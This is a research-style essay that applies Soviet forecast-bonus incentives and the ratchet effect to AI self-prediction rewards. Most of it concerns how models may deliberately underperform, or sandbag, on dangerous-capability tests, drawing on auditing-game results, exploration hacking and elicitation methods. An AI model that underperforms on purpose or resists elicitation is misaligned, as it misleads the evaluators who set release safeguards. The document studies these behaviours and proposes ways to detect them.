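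Let ŷ be the output that the manager forecasts and y the actual output. Leaving out fixed amounts, the bonus is

βŷ + α(y − ŷ) if output meets or exceeds the forecast, and

βŷ − γ(ŷ − y) if output falls short,

where α is smaller than β, β is smaller than γ, and all three are positive. A higher forecast raises the bonus by β per unit. Exceeding the forecast still pays, but less than forecasting the extra output would have done, and falling short costs more than the high forecast gained. Soviet standards required α to be at least 30% below β and γ to be at least 30% above it.

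With β = 0.5, α = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, a manager whose factory can make 100 units would get these bonuses:

| Forecast | Output | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 60 | 100 | 38 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 120 | 100 | 44 |

A manager who forecasts 60 units and makes only 60 has forecast perfectly but gets the smallest bonus in the table. With the same forecast, making 100 units would add 8 to the bonus. Forecasting 100 and making 100 would add another 12.

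The same bonus can be written as 0.5 for each unit made, minus 0.3 for each unit of error in the forecast. An unexpected extra unit therefore earns 0.5 and loses 0.3. A sound reward for a model must likewise give more for an unexpected success than it deducts for the forecast error. That condition is easier to meet here because each unit of error reduces the bonus by the same amount, whereas under a squared penalty each further unit reduces it by more than the last.

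Managers seldom know exactly what they can produce. Raising the forecast by one unit gains β − α if output exceeds the forecast and loses γ − β if it falls short. Weitzman shows that managers should choose the forecast that output has a (γ − β)/(γ − α) chance of reaching. With the coefficients above, this chance is 50%, so the manager should forecast the median. If γ is 1.1 instead of 0.8, the manager should choose a lower forecast, which output has a two-thirds chance of reaching.

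This makes the rule suitable for predicting a score on a whole test but not for stating confidence in a single answer. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, its median result is failure, and its best forecast under these coefficients is zero. A model with a 45% chance should also forecast zero, so the trainer couldn't tell the two apart. But neither model would gain by failing on purpose, because after a forecast of zero, a right answer still earns 0.2 and a wrong one earns nothing.

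### Effort, risk and private knowledge

The table leaves out the manager's effort. Suppose the manager values the effort of making each unit at 0.3. After a forecast of 60, making the remaining 40 units would bring in 8 but take effort valued at 12, so the manager stops at 60. Stopping sooner would be worse, because the manager loses 0.8 for each unit short of the forecast. The manager would still do better to forecast and make 100, which leaves 20 after subtracting effort, compared with 12. Only a manager who has already forecast too low therefore has a reason to stop early. Weitzman notes that effort tends to bring output closer to the announced target, which planners like because it makes the forecast more dependable. The same tendency is harmful for a developer who wants to know the most a model can do.

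Weitzman's model also predicts that managers who dislike risk will forecast lower, because falling short costs them more than exceeding the forecast earns. In a budgeting experiment Young published in 1985, risk aversion affected how much slack people built into their budgets, meaning how far they set a target below what they could achieve. Whether their superiors knew what they could achieve had no significant effect on slack.

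Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) varied both how subordinates were paid and whether superiors knew how much they could produce. People acting as subordinates helped set their own budgets and then performed a production task. One pay scheme rewarded honest budgets, and the other encouraged slack, which is the gap between expected performance and the budget. When superiors knew how much the subordinates could produce, slack didn't differ significantly between the two schemes. When only the subordinates knew, slack was significantly lower under the scheme that rewarded honesty. Because slack is measured against expected performance, this is mainly evidence about honest forecasting. It doesn't show that anyone who set a low budget then worked less to match it.

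### When good results raise the next target

Weitzman's rule removes the reason to forecast low within one period, but planners also use this year's results to set next year's terms. Under the Soviet scheme, planners first set a provisional target and a bonus for meeting it, and the manager earned β for each unit forecast above that target. Suppose each extra unit produced raises next year's provisional target by half a unit, while the bonus for meeting it stays the same. With β = 0.5, each extra unit costs the manager 0.25 next year, more than the 0.2 earned for exceeding this year's forecast by a unit. If the higher target stays in place for three years, the cost is 0.75, which is also more than the 0.5 earned for a unit forecast in advance, so the manager gains by forecasting and producing less.

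Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman left it out of his formal analysis but expected the reform to weaken it, because planners were supposed to fix the terms for five years at a time. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, extended the analysis to two periods in which planners adjust targets to past performance. In lecture slides, Grigoriadis attributes the scheme's failure in practice to the ratchet effect, since planners raised the target for the next period. A trainer who keeps updating the labels creates the same incentive for a model that takes later rewards into account.

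### How far the comparison holds

Weitzman's central result assumes only that the manager prefers a larger bonus and knows what the enterprise can produce, so the arithmetic applies equally to a model that maximizes its reward. Experiments on people are a much weaker guide to how such a model would behave.

People have reasons to succeed besides what they are paid. Schlappe's students probably wanted to think of themselves as sensitive to others, and Clark and Friesen's students may have enjoyed winning. An employee who fails on purpose also risks a reputation for incompetence, which could harm them more than a forecasting bonus would help. A model's training reward may not include any similar incentive to succeed, so even though people rarely failed rounds on purpose, this is little reassurance about a model whose reward favours failing.

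A tired worker gains from doing less even if nobody rewards accurate forecasts. A model has a comparable reason to do less only if training has given it one, for example by penalizing long answers. A study of people who hold back may therefore overstate how much they underperform because of their forecasts.

People also respond to payments differently from a model in training. Clark and Friesen's students read the rules and played 40 paid rounds, and they could easily have ignored a gain of a twentieth of a point. In reinforcement learning, an advantage that small can add up over thousands of updates.

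## What matching underperformance would do to tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or giving expert help with biological weapons, and use the results to decide which safeguards a release needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model that underperforms on these tests could be released with fewer safeguards than it needs.

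*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, describes how Anthropic tied test results to action. The first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and listed the safeguards each level required. It also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers Risk Reports and their review by outsiders.

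Developers have no fixed rule for combining different kinds of evidence in such a report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could cleanly verify. Direct tests can also be hazardous. The UK AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, and resumed most of its testing only after tightening security (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A model's own estimate is easy and safe to collect, so developers may be tempted to use it as extra evidence.

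### One piece of evidence that looks like two

Suppose a developer asks a model how it will do on a hacking test. The model predicts that it will solve almost nothing, and its score matches. The match seems to rule out bad luck, but the prediction and the score count as two pieces of evidence that the model can't hack only if it would have got the same score whatever it had predicted.

In an invented example, a developer thinks before the test that there is a 20% chance the model is capable of serious hacking. An incapable model gives a low estimate of its own score 90% of the time and always scores low. A capable model gives a low estimate half the time, because models know their own abilities poorly. The table compares a capable model whose score doesn't depend on its estimate with one that always scores low after giving a low estimate.

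| | Capable, score independent | Capable, score follows estimate | Incapable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a low estimate | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Then gets a low score | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Does both | 5% | 50% | 90% |

If the score is independent of the estimate, the chance that the model is capable falls from 20% to about 1.4% (0.01 out of 0.73). If the score follows the estimate, the chance falls only to about 12% (0.10 out of 0.82). The low estimate alone would lower it that far, so the test adds no information.

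Asking for the estimate can therefore make the test less informative. If the developer had not asked, and a capable model then got a low score only 10% of the time, a low score alone would have reduced the chance that the model is capable to 2.4%. In this example, an independent estimate lowers that figure by one percentage point, while an estimate that the model acts on raises it by nearly ten. If the developer thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the model underperforms to match its estimates, a low score is more reassuring when nobody has asked for one.

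Matching underperformance would also defeat one check for sandbagging. An evaluator might look for models that predict success and then fail, which could mean they are holding back. A model that fails in order to match its low estimate shows no gap between prediction and result.

A forecast from a different model avoids the problem, provided the tested model never sees it. It may also be at least as accurate as the tested model's own. Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave on other tests. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. The models also did no better with their own records than with another model's. Most of these evaluations measured behaviour rather than ability, but the results give little reason to think that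 a model's self-estimate draws on knowledge that another forecaster lacks.

### From ordinary training to a misleading test

A badly designed reward can make a dangerous-capability test understate a model's abilities only if the model first learns to fail on ordinary tasks. The model must then carry that habit over to dangerous tasks and keep failing when the developer tries to elicit its full ability.

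The experiments by Tan and colleagues show that models can learn to underperform in this way, and that the effect can be stronger on hard questions. Under Brier-2, which rewards correctness too little, their model got 53% of easy reading questions and 10% of hard ones right, compared with 63% and 21% after training for correctness alone. It lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This pattern is worrying for dangerous-capability tests, which often contain tasks that a model can solve only some of the time. Rewards that make failing worthwhile don't always have this effect, however. Tan and colleagues point out that Damani and colleagues also trained models under such rewards and found no clear evidence of underperformance on practical datasets.

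Nobody seems to have tested whether models that learn to underperform to match their self-estimates also do so on dangerous tasks. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy on the same kinds of question they used for training. The closest evidence comes from Cedar, a model that Taylor and colleagues trained to imitate a weaker model on school mathematics and general text. Cedar also underperformed on hacking, programming and science tests, although none of its training data came from those tests. A second model, Oak, learned to underperform on imitation hacking tasks and underperformed only on hacking. Underperformance can therefore spread from harmless tasks to dangerous ones, but how far depends on the training. Cedar's training was meant to make it underperform broadly, and neither model was responding to a self-estimate.

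A model may also learn a broader habit than matching its estimates. Tan and colleagues' models could have learned simply to give up on hard questions, whether or not anyone asks for their confidence. That habit would lower a score on a hacking test just as much, and leaving out the request for an estimate would not prevent it.

Researchers have tried to elicit hidden ability from models that underperform for other reasons, but apparently not from models that learned to fail when rewarded for accurate self-prediction.

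### Can training remove sandbagging wherever answers can be checked?

There is an optimistic argument that ordinary training can bring out an ability that a model has but isn't using. Training doesn't need to teach the model anything new, only to make it use what it knows, and rewarding right answers should do that when the developer can check them. Many dangerous tasks are easy to check, even for people who couldn't do them. In a typical hacking exercise, for example, the model has to find a secret string of text on a protected computer, and a program can confirm whether it has the right one.

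The argument is strongest when the developer can also do the task, and so can show the model what success looks like. If the developer can only recognize success, the argument is weaker, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries.

Checking an answer shows whether it is right, but the trainer still decides what to reward. If a coupled reward favours a wrong answer after a low estimate, a more reliable checker also makes the incentive to fail more reliable. Tan and colleagues' models learned to fail on mathematics and reading questions with known answers, which are the tasks where the optimistic argument should work best. Training a model on checkable tasks therefore isn't enough to rule out sandbagging, because the developer also has to know that the reward favoured success.

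Under this argument, the developer can still try to remedy the underperformance by no longer asking for estimates and retraining the model with a reward for correctness alone. This may well work if the underperformance is only a habit, unless the model now answers "Unknown" every time, because reinforcement learning would then have no correct answers to reward.

### When further training limits what a model could do

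A developer who elicits a higher score learns that the model can do at least that well. But to make a safety decision, the developer needs an upper limit on what the model could do after release.

The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research's analysis *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains when training on demonstrations can provide one. This training should bring a model up to the standard of the demonstrations, or to the highest standard it can imitate if that is lower. Suppose a developer trains a model on the moves of chess grandmasters. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably couldn't play at grandmaster level before the training either. If it now plays as well as a grandmaster, it may have been able to play even better all along, because imitating grandmasters wouldn't reveal any greater skill.

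Even the first conclusion assumes that the model would succeed in the same way as a person. A model might fail when it imitates a human hacker but succeed by trying thousands of variations or breaking the problem up differently. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds ordinary reasons why training might not reveal a capability. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them, and the training tasks may differ too much from the test. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the training may never correct a model that sandbags on only one of the other five. Training on the test tasks themselves avoids this gap but can teach the model a skill it didn't have, which makes the estimate too high.

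The same analysis describes a dilemma for a sandbagging model. If it underperforms on many tasks, ordinary training is likely to correct it, and if it underperforms on only a few, its low scores on those look odd beside the rest. This is mildly reassuring about matching underperformance, since a habit learned on ordinary tasks should show up there, where developers work hard to raise scores. It is less reassuring if the model underperforms only on hard problems, where low scores don't look odd.

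In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training directly. They taught a 14-billion-parameter model to write faulty code whenever a task contained a sign of a safety test. Its code passed about 65% of checks without the sign and about 20% with it. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by rewarding good code. This worked on a version trained only briefly to underperform, but a more thoroughly trained version hardly improved. When they instead trained the models on examples of good code, both versions recovered fully, the first in about 80 training steps and the second in about 100. The examples were filtered for quality and came from a much smaller model, so the developer didn't need an expert as capable as the model under test.

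Reinforcement learning did worse on models that failed in a uniform way, and better where the reward gave credit for partial success. Models that have learned to answer "Unknown" fail very uniformly, so a developer who suspects this habit should probably train on correct examples before using rewards. Partial credit also helps, because the model can be rewarded before it solves a whole task.

Jang and colleagues deliberately built the resistance into their models, which all came from one model family. They also found that current frontier models don't resist training in this way unless they are given a lot of information about their situation.

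### An exercise in catching sandbagging models

Taylor and colleagues tested how well auditors can find underperformance when they don't know where it is. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden signal, so the team could prove they still had the ability. The other three were benign, though two had harmless habits that might look suspicious. A second team then had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

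The auditors first spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal states. They then had up to 80 more hours when they could also train the models. The table shows the probability they gave that each model was sandbagging. To classify a model correctly, they had to give a probability of at least 90% for a sandbagging model and no more than 50% for a benign one.

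| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

They got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model they would release. They were most suspicious of Yew because they had expected a model of its apparent size to do better, but it was a copy of a small model they already trusted, padded to look larger. The rules may have led them to overstate their confidence, but they had no reliable way to tell a weak model from one that was holding back.

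Prompting raised the scores of benign models about as often as those of sandbagging ones. Probes for signs of deception in the models' internal states correctly flagged Cedar, but they also flagged the harmless habits, so the auditors didn't trust the probes. Taylor and colleagues later added random noise to the models' weights, which sometimes raised scores but didn't clearly separate the two groups.

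For both sandbagging models, training on a single correct example of a test task recovered all the hidden ability on that test. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Oak had been hiding only 13 points, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much a model was holding back. Benign models also improved, with Baobab gaining 10 points on difficult science questions and the small trusted model gaining 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

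Training models on one test was a less dependable way to recover their performance on another. Cedar improved by 17 points on hacking after training on a science question. Oak's hacking score didn't improve after training on other tasks, which is why the auditors wrongly cleared it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't recover any of their lost performance. A developer who trains away underperformance on harmless tasks therefore can't assume that the model has also stopped underperforming on dangerous ones.

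Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on examples of the test task. They caution that their models may be easier to correct than ones that sandbag for their own reasons, and that ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate error rates. A newer paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), reports that sandbagging comes with systematic changes in a model's internal organization, which researchers can use to guide attempts to recover the hidden capability.

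Taylor and colleagues list the models' self-evaluations among the methods they didn't investigate, so the exercise doesn't show whether asking the models for self-estimates would have helped or misled the auditors.

### Testing whether the estimate affects the score

The simplest test for matching underperformance is to give a model the same tasks with and without asking it to estimate its own score, and compare the results. Detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,600 attempts in each condition if the model succeeds about half the time. Asking for an estimate might also change the score for reasons other than sandbagging, for example by making the model plan more carefully. A third condition that asks the model to estimate another model's score could control for this.

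No published study appears to have made this comparison. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close. It collects models' confidence before and after they answer, on 1,800 questions in each subject, but it compares the quality of the estimates, not the models' scores. The estimates made after answering were usually somewhat more accurate. This is slight evidence against a strong matching habit, which would tend to make the earlier estimates look unusually accurate, at least if the models could see them while answering.

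A second test is to hide the estimate from the instance of the model that does the task. Barkan and colleagues already collected estimates and solutions with separate prompts. The estimate prompt told the model not to solve the problem and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. That warning could push estimates down, but the model had little opportunity to match them if it couldn't see them later. The test still needs a second group of attempts in which the model sees its estimate. If scores on tasks with low estimates are lower in that group than when the estimate is hidden, seeing the estimate is affecting performance.

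Hiding the estimate doesn't help if the model can predict it. If a model always gives low estimates for hacking tasks, any instance of it could predict that the estimate was probably low. Assigning estimates at random solves this, because the experimenter can then compare the model's performance under high and low estimates on the same task. But the model may detect that it didn't write the estimate attributed to it. To avoid this, the experimenter could ask the model for an estimate many times, randomly pick one of the higher or lower answers, and let the model continue from there.

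Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, came closest to running this experiment. They asked Gemma 3 27B 500 multiple-choice questions, each with an added option to abstain, which it was told to choose if no answer was clearly correct. They then raised or lowered the model's confidence by directly changing its internal activity. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions at its lowest confidence and 7.0% at its highest. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. If abstentions had counted as wrong, its score would have risen from about 20% to about 50%.

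Low confidence can therefore hide much of what a model knows, even if the model isn't trying to match anything. However, Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's internal confidence rather than a stated estimate, and their instructions invited it to abstain. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) shows that words can also shift self-estimates. Encouragement raised them steadily and some kinds of criticism lowered them, but both might also affect performance directly, so they can't replace random assignment.

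The table shows what each test should find for a model that gets a low score after a low estimate.

| Reason for the low score | No estimate requested | Estimate hidden | Higher estimate assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the ability | Still low | Still low | Still low |
| Score depends on the estimate | Rises | Rises if the model can't guess it | Rises |
| Gives up on all hard tasks | Still low | Still low | Probably still low |

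The middle row covers both a model that underperforms so that its score matches its estimate and one that tries less hard after reading the estimate. In either case, the estimate and the score aren't independent evidence. A model that gives up on every hard task gets the same results in these tests as one that lacks the ability, so the evaluator would still need to train the model on correct examples to find out which it is.

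Before relying on such tests, researchers could try them on models known to have the problem. They could train a small model on mathematics with a reward that makes failing worthwhile, then measure it on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, with and without an estimate, before and after elicitation. Tan and colleagues' experiments already cover the training step. Researchers could also test a second model, trained with a correctness reward of 1, to measure how often the tests raise false alarms.
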